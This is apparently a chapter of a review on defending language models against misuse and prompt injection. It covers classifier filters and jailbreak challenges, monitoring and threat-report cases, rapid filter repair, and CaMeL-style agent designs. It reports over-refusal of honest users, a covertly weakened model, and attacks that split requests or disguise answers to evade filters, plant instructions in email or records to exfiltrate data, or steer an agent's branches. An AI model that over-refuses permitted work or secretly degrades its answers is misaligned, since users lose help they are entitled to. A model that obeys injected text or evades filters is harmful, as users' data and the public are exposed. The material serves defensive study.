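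Under the break-even rule, even this kind of filter is easy to justify when the harms are severe. If A is 0.38 points, B is the drop from 86% to 4.4%, and a successful jailbreak does as much harm as 1,000 mistaken refusals, the filter breaks even when about one request in 215,000 is an attack. If it stopped only 10% of attackers, it would still break even at about one in 26,000. These figures exclude the company's cost of running the filter on every request.

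### What the public challenge found

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version that guarded against eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak, one that produced detailed answers to all eight questions, and that another had a borderline one.

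Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than real misuse. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged throughout, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. Both points are fair, but participants had only a week, and a real attacker may have much longer.

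The result partly supports both sides. The defense stopped nearly everyone who attacked it, but the others could have gained the same access if the finders of the one universal jailbreak had shared it.

### What changed in 2026

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the old design. Some attacks split a harmful request into parts that looked harmless, and others made the model disguise its answer so that the output filter, which received only the answer, let it through. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two filters with one that checks the answer together with the question.

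This took more computation, so they added a lighter first stage that screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the full filter. In the final version, the first stage is the linear probe, which adds almost no computation because it reuses values the model has already computed. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full filter, and the system then combines the scores from both stages.

Using two stages mainly saves money. It doesn't force an attacker to defeat both, because an attack that evades the probe never reaches the second stage. The probe therefore has to be sensitive enough that it also flags many harmless exchanges, but the second stage clears most of these, so few are refused.

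The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real requests refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
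| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. Its lower rate of vulnerabilities is encouraging but is based on only one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The tests also differed in the models protected, the questions and the rewards.

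The reduction in computation is much clearer. Anthropic says the new filter adds about 1%, down from 23.7%. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt old design in the table, the drop is about a third. Anthropic measured the new rate in a shadow deployment, running the filter on a month of real traffic and recording what it would have done without blocking anyone.

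Expert red teamers outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The bill for honest users

A filter that refuses 0.05% of requests refuses 500 in every million. Suppose ten of those million requests come from attackers and the filter catches all ten. The other 490 refusals, or 98% of the total, affect honest users. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters' mistakes were more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student may get refusals that most users never see.

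Many published defenses have worse side effects and achieve less. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 of them on six small open models in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026). The most effective was Self-Defend, which makes the model examine a request before answering it. With Self-Defend, Mistral's model answered 1% of unsafe requests instead of 28%, but Google's Gemma refused more than half of a set of safe questions that contained sensitive words. Those questions were designed to provoke mistakes, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Self-Defend also made models less accurate on subjects such as health and law.

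Some defenses made the models less safe. Rewording each request before passing it to Meta's Llama raised the share of unsafe requests the model answered from 7.5% to 31.5%. Another defense, an instruction to put safety before helpfulness, worked better than any other on DeepSeek's model but more than tripled the rate on Llama. A developer therefore can't assume that a defense tested on one model will help another.

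Zhang and colleagues also found that SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of a request, had the highest running costs and, for most models, only a small effect on unsafe requests. The test was somewhat unfair, because SmoothLLM is meant to stop jailbreaks and these requests were plain ones. The results also come from small models, so they provide little evidence about filters like Anthropic's. They still show why a developer should measure A as carefully as B.

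Users may object even more strongly to a defense whose effects they can't see. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company backed down after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Users can rephrase a question or go elsewhere after an open refusal, but they may rely on a deliberately weakened answer because they don't know it was weakened.

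### When one jailbreak leads to a suspension

What happened with Claude Fable 5 also shows how much can depend on what people count as a failure. On 12 June 2026, shortly after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to it and a related model, Mythos 5. Moon (2026) reports in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for all customers.

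According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not detail its security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbroken model found a few minor, known software flaws. It says other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an interest in downplaying the problem. Fable 5 was available again by mid-July, when FAR.AI tested it.

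If a single narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, probably no current model could stay on the market. Anthropic suspects that nobody can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Under the break-even rule, the decision depends instead on how much harm the jailbreak adds. Anthropic said it added very little, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But if so, blocking those requests also did little good.

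### Attackers who go elsewhere

The break-even rule can account for this. If a share s of the attackers whom a defense stops get equally good help from another source, the benefit shrinks from B to (1 − s) × B. If nine in ten do, attackers must be about ten times as common for the defense to break even. In the chemical weapons example, the threshold would rise from one request in 215,000 to about one in 21,500.

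The share depends partly on what other companies do. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could look for a model with weaker safeguards. This is a better argument for improving the weakest safeguards than for abandoning the strongest, because each company's defense is more valuable when its competitors' defenses are good too. Weak safeguards can also improve quickly. Timm and colleagues' expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 did no better in the other areas they tested.

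Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem. A filter on a company's servers can't stop an attacker who runs a similar open-weight model and removes any filter that came with it. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the gap is similar for dangerous abilities, a perfect filter on today's best closed model would keep those abilities from attackers for only about four months.

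The value of those months depends on what defenders can do with them. If a new model can find a serious flaw in widely used software, the software's developers may be able to fix it before an open model can find it. Four months is much less useful against a biological weapon, because developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes longer.

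## Should misuse be blocked in advance or caught and answered?

Filters like Anthropic's are meant to stop harmful answers before they reach the user. Companies that protect computer networks also block attacks in advance, but they assume some will succeed, so they employ people to find intruders and limit the damage. Developers of language models now also look for users who get past their filters and try to limit the damage.

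### From stolen passwords to banned accounts

Suppose a thief signs in to a company's network at three in the morning with an employee's stolen password. The network logs which account signed in, from where, and which files were opened. A program compares the log with the employee's usual habits and raises an alarm. An investigator phones the employee, who was asleep, and finds sign-ins to two other accounts from the same internet address. The security team locks all three accounts, changes the passwords and repairs the weakness that exposed them. It then sends the address to other companies so they can search their own logs for it.

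In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues recommended similar habits to machine learning engineers. They had tested the security of machine learning systems with millions of users, and had full access to the designs. Even attackers who knew every component seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so the team suggested that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs, much as a cash machine keeps a card after several wrong PINs.

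Repairs were harder because other programs often depended on a model's output, so engineers couldn't quickly replace the model when someone found a weakness. Evtimov and colleagues had more success leaving the model alone and putting separate guard programs around it, which engineers could update as soon as they learned of a new attack. They also proposed a public database of failures, patterned after the one software engineers use for known security flaws.

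A developer that runs a language model on its own servers can follow the same cycle. Classifiers scan the traffic for signs of misuse. Investigators review the flagged accounts' activity and look for related accounts, such as those with the same payment details. The developer then bans the accounts, trains its filters on what the investigators found, and warns other companies and the authorities.

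A filter has to block or allow a request within seconds, usually based on one conversation. An investigator can take days and read everything an account has done, but by then the user already has the answers.

### Ten malicious conversations in a million

Misuse is hard to detect mainly because it is rare. Suppose 10 conversations in a million are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about ten malicious conversations and 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. The general formula for the share of real alarms is

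q × c / [q × c + (1 − q) × e],

where q is the share of conversations that are malicious, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and e is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. Raising c to 100% would barely help, because there would still be 1,000 false alarms. Cutting e to 0.01% would raise the share of real alarms to about 9%.

A second check can be slower and more thorough, because it examines only about 1,010 conversations. Suppose it also flags 95% of the malicious ones and 1% of the false alarms.

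| | Malicious | Harmless | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the first check | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| After the second check | 9.4 | 10 | 48% |

If a person needs ten minutes to read each flagged conversation, the second check reduces the work from 168 hours to about three.

However, many of the first check's false alarms will come from people such as crime novelists and security teachers, whose harmless questions resemble malicious ones. A second check that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations might also flag 20% of these false alarms. That would leave 200 of them, and fewer than 5% of the remaining alarms would be real. The developer therefore has to measure the second check's error rate on conversations that the first one flagged.

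Investigators can also count flags per account. With the first detector, an honest user with 100 conversations has almost a 10% chance of getting at least one flag, but only about a 0.015% chance of getting three or more. Someone with 20 malicious conversations would get at least three flags 96% of the time, even if the detector caught only 30% of those conversations. These figures assume that the flags are independent, but a chemist who asks about toxic compounds every day may get dozens of flags, so a person should look at the account before anyone bans it.

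### Repairing a filter from one example

Once investigators find a jailbreak, the developer has to stop other people from using it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced what appears to be the first benchmark for this step. It uses six kinds of jailbreak to attack three models, each with a filter on the user's input. The defender gets a few successful examples of each kind and updates the defense. The benchmark then tests the updated defense against the same kinds of jailbreak with different harmful requests, and against altered versions, such as one that disguises the request in a different code. A separate test measures how many harmless requests the updated system refuses.

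All five defenses in the comparison began by generating more examples. A language model read a successful jailbreak and wrote others in the same style for different harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts for each kind of jailbreak. The best defense retrained the input filter on the results. After one example of each kind, it cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded by 99.6% for the original kinds and by 93.6% for the altered versions. Attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time on average across both tests with the extra examples, and 12% without them.

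In another defense, which needed less computation, a language model wrote text patterns for the system to block. This also stopped the original kinds of jailbreak well but did noticeably worse on the altered ones. A pattern can match the wording of one jailbreak and miss another that works in the same way.

Updating the best defense only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. But Peng and colleagues trained the filter and measured refusals with harmless requests from the same collection, so a developer might see more mistaken refusals in real traffic.

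The altered attacks came from a fixed list, and nobody studied the updated filter to find a way around it, so this is a static test by the standard of *The Attacker Moves Second*. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method may be able to design jailbreaks that exploit it. Their benchmark also measures how many examples a developer needs, but not how long the developer takes to find them. It tests the repair but not detection, since it assumes that the developer can recognize a harmful answer after sending it.

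### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

Detection is harder when no single answer looks harmful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic labels the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese state-sponsored. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms, and their software divided each break-in into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, at times carrying out several operations per second.

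The campaign's sustained activity led Anthropic to detect it in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organizations. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate how long it went unnoticed. There was also evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams, which banning its Claude accounts could not undo.

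Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It spread the work over many sessions so that no single session would reveal the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that works without Claude.

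In another case, a Russian procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers and ask for prices, and each of these requests looked mundane. But the manager also used Claude to write briefings for a director, and these openly described how to get around European trade controls. A classifier given only a request for a price quote could not have detected the plan to evade the controls.

A monitor that looks across conversations has a better chance of catching misuse that is spread over several of them. It could summarize each conversation and check whether the summaries add up to a dangerous project, or look for a pace that no person could keep up. Chen, Carlini and Wagner had already proposed a similar approach in 2019, before ChatGPT, for detecting the series of queries an attacker uses to estimate a classifier's gradient. After the espionage case, Anthropic began prototyping early-warning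 systems for autonomous cyberattacks.

The base-rate problem also affects wider searches. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some could also have had harmful uses.

Attackers can also hide the links between conversations. One account in the 2026 report belonged to a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its history mixed their work. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude, to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. The traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners. Other attackers divide their work between AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages,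 in which case no developer sees the whole operation.

### What gave the attackers away

A filter that blocks misuse in advance can also help detect it. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The applicants presented the work as civilian research but planned to do it at a military institute. The blocked request led Anthropic to investigate, and it found an online platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service.

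Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days. The platform's developers also changed its software so that requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic's safeguards had kept Claude from helping with the most sensitive requests, but neither the safeguards nor the bans stopped the research.

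OpenAI has published similar cases since February 2024, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts the total at more than 40 networks by October 2025. Some of these networks return after being exposed. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes new accounts from a Russian influence campaign that the company had exposed a year earlier.

AI companies sometimes learn about misuse from outsiders. A tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT in scams involving fake romances, investments and police fines. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the network may have contacted hundreds of targets before the company banned it, and nobody knows how much money they lost. The tip suggests that OpenAI's own monitoring had missed the network or had not yet shown how serious it was.

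In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned groups of Russian and Iranian accounts. The Russian operators had used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes a researcher who says this helped get them caught. The Iranian operation used ChatGPT to polish articles by invented journalists and offer them to real news outlets. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, and readers had no warning for at least part of that time.

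Attackers' own records aren't always reliable evidence of harm. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, including ones they had played no part in, and CNA reports that OpenAI couldn't confirm all their claims.

### The cases nobody caught

Threat reports describe only the attackers a company found, and Anthropic says it picked notable cases, not typical ones. The number of published cases therefore doesn't measure how common misuse is. If that number falls next year, there may be less misuse, or attackers may have become better at hiding.

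A developer could measure some of the misuse it misses by asking red teamers to pose as malicious customers without warning the investigators. If the investigators find 12 of 20 planted accounts, they probably miss a substantial share of similar attackers. The test provides little evidence about attackers who behave in ways the red team didn't think of.

The method biologists use to count fish in a lake could also estimate how many malicious accounts go undetected. Suppose one detection method finds 40 malicious accounts and another finds 30, with 12 accounts on both lists. The first method found 12 of the second's 30, or 40%, so if the methods are independent, there are about 40 / 0.4 = 100 malicious accounts. The two methods together found 58, which leaves about 42 undetected. The true number is probably higher, since a careful attacker may evade both.

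Preventive filters can also fail without anyone noticing. A developer can count the requests that a filter blocked, but a successful jailbreak may look in the log like any other answered question. If the developer keeps no logs, or nobody examines them, the filter may appear to work after attackers have learned to get past it. Detection can fail unnoticed too, but once investigators find one malicious account, they can review its history and learn what the filters missed. In the Yemeni case, such a review showed that some requests had got through.

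### Verified users and paid reports

For some requests, neither filters nor investigators can tell from the text whether the user means harm. Two of the researchers described in Anthropic's 2026 report used Claude to study venoms and toxins that could lead to either painkillers or weapons. Anthropic had built its biological filter to keep novices away from known weapons, so it let most of this work through. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted users.

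OpenAI took this approach with GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 it said only a small group of testers would have full access to the model's cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A developer that checks who users are and why they need access relies less on guessing intent from each request.

Verified access also reduces the number of honest requests that strict public filters refuse. Suppose a service receives 10,000 advanced cyber requests, 9,900 of them from honest users. A filter that refused every request would turn away all 9,900. If verified users make 90% of the honest requests and are exempt from the filter, it would turn away only 990.

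The check has to rely on more than what a user types into the chat. The espionage group got help from Claude just by claiming to work for security firms. A real identity check is harder to fake, but one group in the 2026 report got around this by tricking people into completing genuine checks on lookalike websites and then taking over their verified sessions. The same group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Strict checks also exclude honest people, such as a hobbyist who finds software flaws but has no employer to vouch for them.

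A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders who report a weakness to the company instead of exploiting or selling it. Peng and colleagues suggest that bounties could help developers find jailbreaks before attackers use them. In their results, one example was often enough to block many similar attacks, which makes each report more valuable. Bounties work best if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and find the same kinds as criminals do.

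People who collect bounties aren't always well-meaning, though. A criminal in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 for ordinary software flaws from two companies the criminal had also broken into and extorted.

### What monitoring costs honest users

Investigators intrude on someone's privacy whenever they examine a conversation, and people ask chatbots about their health, debts and marriages. In the example above, staff who followed up every alarm from the first detector would read 1,000 harmless conversations to find ten malicious ones. The second automated check reduces the number of harmless conversations they read to about ten, which protects privacy as well as saving time.

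The developer has to keep months of conversations to find misuse spread over months, and a hacker or a court order could expose them. Some business customers therefore use services that store no content. The platform for virologists used one to hide its users' questions. A filter can check each request and each answer without storing them, so blocking misuse can be more private than investigating it later.

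### Which harms can wait for an investigation?

Detection works best against slow projects. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each day of noticing an attacker. A theft that takes one day has a 95% chance of finishing unnoticed, but a project that takes 60 days has only about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰). The daily chance won't be constant in practice, and a banned attacker may return with a new account. Even so, this helps explain why monitoring that is useful against slow misuse can be nearly useless against fast misuse.

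Detection and response are well suited to scams and influence campaigns. These usually consist of many small harms, so stopping a network halfway still protects the people it hasn't reached. Filters are a poor main defense because many of these groups' requests are for translation and editing. The Cambodian network used ChatGPT to translate messages, and a filter that refused such requests would also refuse people writing to relatives abroad.

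Defending against cyberattacks requires both blocking misuse in advance and detecting and responding to it. The espionage campaign lasted long enough for investigators to interrupt it, but one of the data thefts in Anthropic's 2026 report took only hours from first access to bulk copying. A developer can refuse the most dangerous requests from the public, allow them for verified users, and monitor everyone for suspicious patterns.

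For weapons that could kill many people, prevention has to come first. Banning an account after a successful attack is useless, and even a 5% chance that the attacker finishes unnoticed is too high. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone when one answer could directly cause great harm. Monitoring is still valuable as a second layer, because building such a weapon usually takes many steps, which gives investigators time. Clymer and colleagues relied on that delay when they gave their hypothetical developer a month to respond.

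Misuse that harms the user also needs to be blocked in advance. If someone in distress asks for encouragement to hurt themselves, a bad answer may harm them within minutes, and banning them afterward could cut them off from help.

Once people can download a model, its developer can no longer log their conversations, ban them or update the copies they already have. One Chinese researcher described in Anthropic's report used both Claude and a model running on a private network while building software to target air defenses, and Anthropic could ban only the Claude account. The developer of a downloadable model therefore has to do most of its work against misuse before release, including deciding whether to release the model.

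## Can a system be built so that a fooled model does little harm?

Refusal training, filters and monitoring depend on recognizing an attack. Security engineers also limit the damage from attacks that nobody recognizes, by giving each program only the access it needs. Saltzer and Schroeder listed this rule, called least privilege, among the design principles in their 1975 tutorial. For example, a program that prints payslips is allowed to read salaries but not change them, so an intruder who takes it over can't use it to alter anyone's pay.

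### Instructions and data in one stream

Security engineers also keep trusted instructions separate from untrusted data. Websites that mixed the two were open to SQL injection, an attack named after the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in the name a visitor types, the visitor can type part of a command instead, and the database will run it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command.

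Prompt injection looks like the same mistake. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) says he named it after SQL injection for that reason. But David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar cure. He makes this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025.

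A database handles commands and stored values differently, whereas a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can put markers around the web page or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but nothing inside the model enforces the boundary. David C therefore thinks it may never be possible to fully prevent prompt injection.

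Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into using its own on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to assume that someone will fool the model, and to limit its actions with ordinary program code. For example, while a model processes text from a stranger, it should have no more privileges than the stranger would. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

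### An assistant that reads and sends mail

Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and send messages. The user asks for a summary of the morning's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. In the usual design, the model decides what to do next after reading each message, so the hidden instruction can influence that decision.

The developer can train the model to ignore such instructions, but Nasr and colleagues got past both trained defenses and filters. Even if training stopped 99% of attempts, a rate Willison calls "a failing grade" in application security, a criminal who wrote to 100,000 users would succeed with about 1,000 of them.

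The developer could instead prevent the assistant from sending mail while it summarizes. The hidden instruction might still fool the model, but the model couldn't forward anything. This works well for summaries, but not when the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting, since that task requires both reading and sending.

### How CaMeL handles the request

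Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the university ETH Zurich designed CaMeL in 2025 for tasks like this. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two language models, one that plans and one that reads. Willison explains how CaMeL would handle the reminder to Bob:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
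2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees the email.
3. The reading model receives the email and returns an address. It can't use any tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Anything the program derives from the address inherits these labels.
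5. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy, a short piece of code that allows or refuses the action based on the labels. If the address isn't on a trusted list, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

An instruction to forward bank statements would reach only the reading model, which can't send anything, and the program has no step that fetches bank statements. But the attacker could still make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original proposal had this weakness, and CaMeL added the labels and policies to fix it.

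In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state the guarantee precisely. Untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add an action the program doesn't contain, even if the attacker completely controls the reading model's answers.

The policies protect the data passed to each action only as well as they are written. Willison worries about asking ordinary users to think through security rules. Users who have to approve too many actions may also start approving everything.

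CaMeL checks each policy only when the program reaches the action it governs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it starts. For example, if a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, this check can reject a program that has no approval step and send it back to the planning model for repair.

### Where the guarantee stops

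*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a leak that CaMeL's labels miss. Suppose a program sets a value to "yes" and changes it to "no" if the user's bank balance is below $10,000. Otherwise it leaves the value alone, so the interpreter doesn't label the value as secret. If a later step sends an email only when the value is "yes", the email reveals that the balance is at least $10,000. A stranger's email can't make the planning model write such a program, so this leak seems less urgent than a badly chosen policy.

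The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the applicants' records from a database, and the records contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent had the records summarized and pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which handled messaging. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

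Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send instructions and data to each other separately, much as parameterised queries do for databases. They tested the fix on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals, after dividing each simulated workplace's tools among several agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded on an average of 12.9% of attacked tasks without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0% with the fix.

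### What it costs in usefulness

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against CaMeL, which is consistent with CaMeL's guarantee that untrusted text can't add actions. However, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, a competing system, completed 59. SecureClaw's designers ran the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code for it, so CaMeL might do better in a test run by someone else.

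CaMeL loses usefulness partly because the planning model has to write the program before seeing any of the data. If a user asks the assistant to do everything on a list that a manager emailed, the right actions depend on the email's contents, which the planning model can't read. The planning model also needs a description of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added one to every tool.

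Even with those descriptions, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a multi-agent benchmark of industrial maintenance work. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better planning models may reduce it. These tests ran CaMeL without policies, which can lower completion further. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's policies halved its usefulness. Their own agent, with its checks always on, did about as well as CaMeL without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, so strict checks don't always have to reduce usefulness this much.

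CaMeL also takes more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median AgentDojo task needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defense. According to *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was significantly slower than defenses that only filter text or add instructions, because its programs are longer than an ordinary tool call.

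Planning actions in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because what they should click depends on what appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version for these agents that kept up to 57% of the performance of large commercial models. All of these results come from benchmarks, so they don't show how often customers using a commercial product would run into the limits.

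### Six ways to limit an agent

CaMeL is designed to keep an assistant fairly general. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend building narrower agents, because they doubt that general-purpose ones can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. Their central rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

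| Design | How it limits the model | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, but the agent can do only what is on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document sorted wrongly |
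| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads but has no tools | Control what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before it reads untrusted text, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen from the request |

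Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that planning first would make a mail assistant only slightly less useful, because incoming messages should rarely decide which actions it takes. But if the user replies to an attacker's email, instructions hidden in that email could still make the assistant put confidential information into the reply, encoded in characters that don't appear on the screen. Even a user who carefully checked the reply before sending it could miss them.

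### Managing the risk without a robust model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue more broadly in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that most companies don't need robust models, because they can change the system around the model to make attacks rarer or less damaging.

The break-even rule for imperfect defenses applies to the choice between a robust model and an ordinary one. If all mistakes cost the same, the robust model is worth using only if the accuracy it loses is less than the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. For an ordinary model with 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the limit is 0.95 percentage points. This limit is generous to the robust model because it assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the robust one. It also leaves out the cost of training. If a company halves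 the number of attacks by requiring a credit card at sign-up, the acceptable loss also halves.

A Chinese government tax office used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals got past it with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office could have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key, which would have made a better face recognition model unnecessary.

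They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They also recommend robust models for antivirus software, because attackers can buy a copy and study it for as long as they like. Most of their examples are classifiers, and they estimate the likelihood of attacks partly from their own judgment. A mail assistant can't require a credit card from everyone who sends its user a message, but its developer can still follow their advice by limiting what the assistant can do.

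### When the user is the attacker

Designs like CaMeL protect users from third parties, but they do little against misuse, where the user is the attacker and the harmful output is the text itself. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so separating instructions from data doesn't stop a user who asks how to make a nerve agent. Taking away the model's tools doesn't help either, because the user only needs the answer.

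Least privilege can prevent misuse of narrow products. A shop's chatbot that only chooses from a fixed list of replies can't explain how to make a weapon. A general chatbot has to write freely to be useful, so its developer still needs refusal training, filters and account monitoring.

An honest user's request can also contain an attack, for example if the user copies text from a malicious website. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the user's first request among three gaps to close before companies rely on CaMeL. The other two are manipulated outputs and indirect leaks of information.

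### What the design leaves to the model

Researchers who train and benchmark models can reply that a model's own resistance still matters wherever the system's design leaves it a choice. For example, CaMeL wouldn't necessarily block the flour advertisement hidden on the recipe website, because the model that reads the page could include the advertisement in its summary without using any tools.

The reading model can also influence actions. Suppose a user tells the assistant to pay an invoice if the supplier's email includes proof of delivery. A dishonest supplier could hide an instruction in the email that makes the reading model report proof when there is none. The program would then pay, because the user allowed for this payment and the supplier is on the trusted list. If better training cut the reading model's chance of being fooled from 20% to 2%, it would prevent nine in ten of these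 payments. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this kind of attack "branch steering" and reports that some attacks still worked after the system's designers added further defenses.

Some models also resist known attacks without CaMeL. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, no attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded in any of the 949 attacked tasks, even with no added defense. Against those attacks, CaMeL could only have made GPT-5.5 less useful. But they warn that the attacks may have failed because they were weak, and note that large-scale adaptive red teaming has found successful attacks on every leading model it covered.

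## Does the field need standard benchmarks to make progress?

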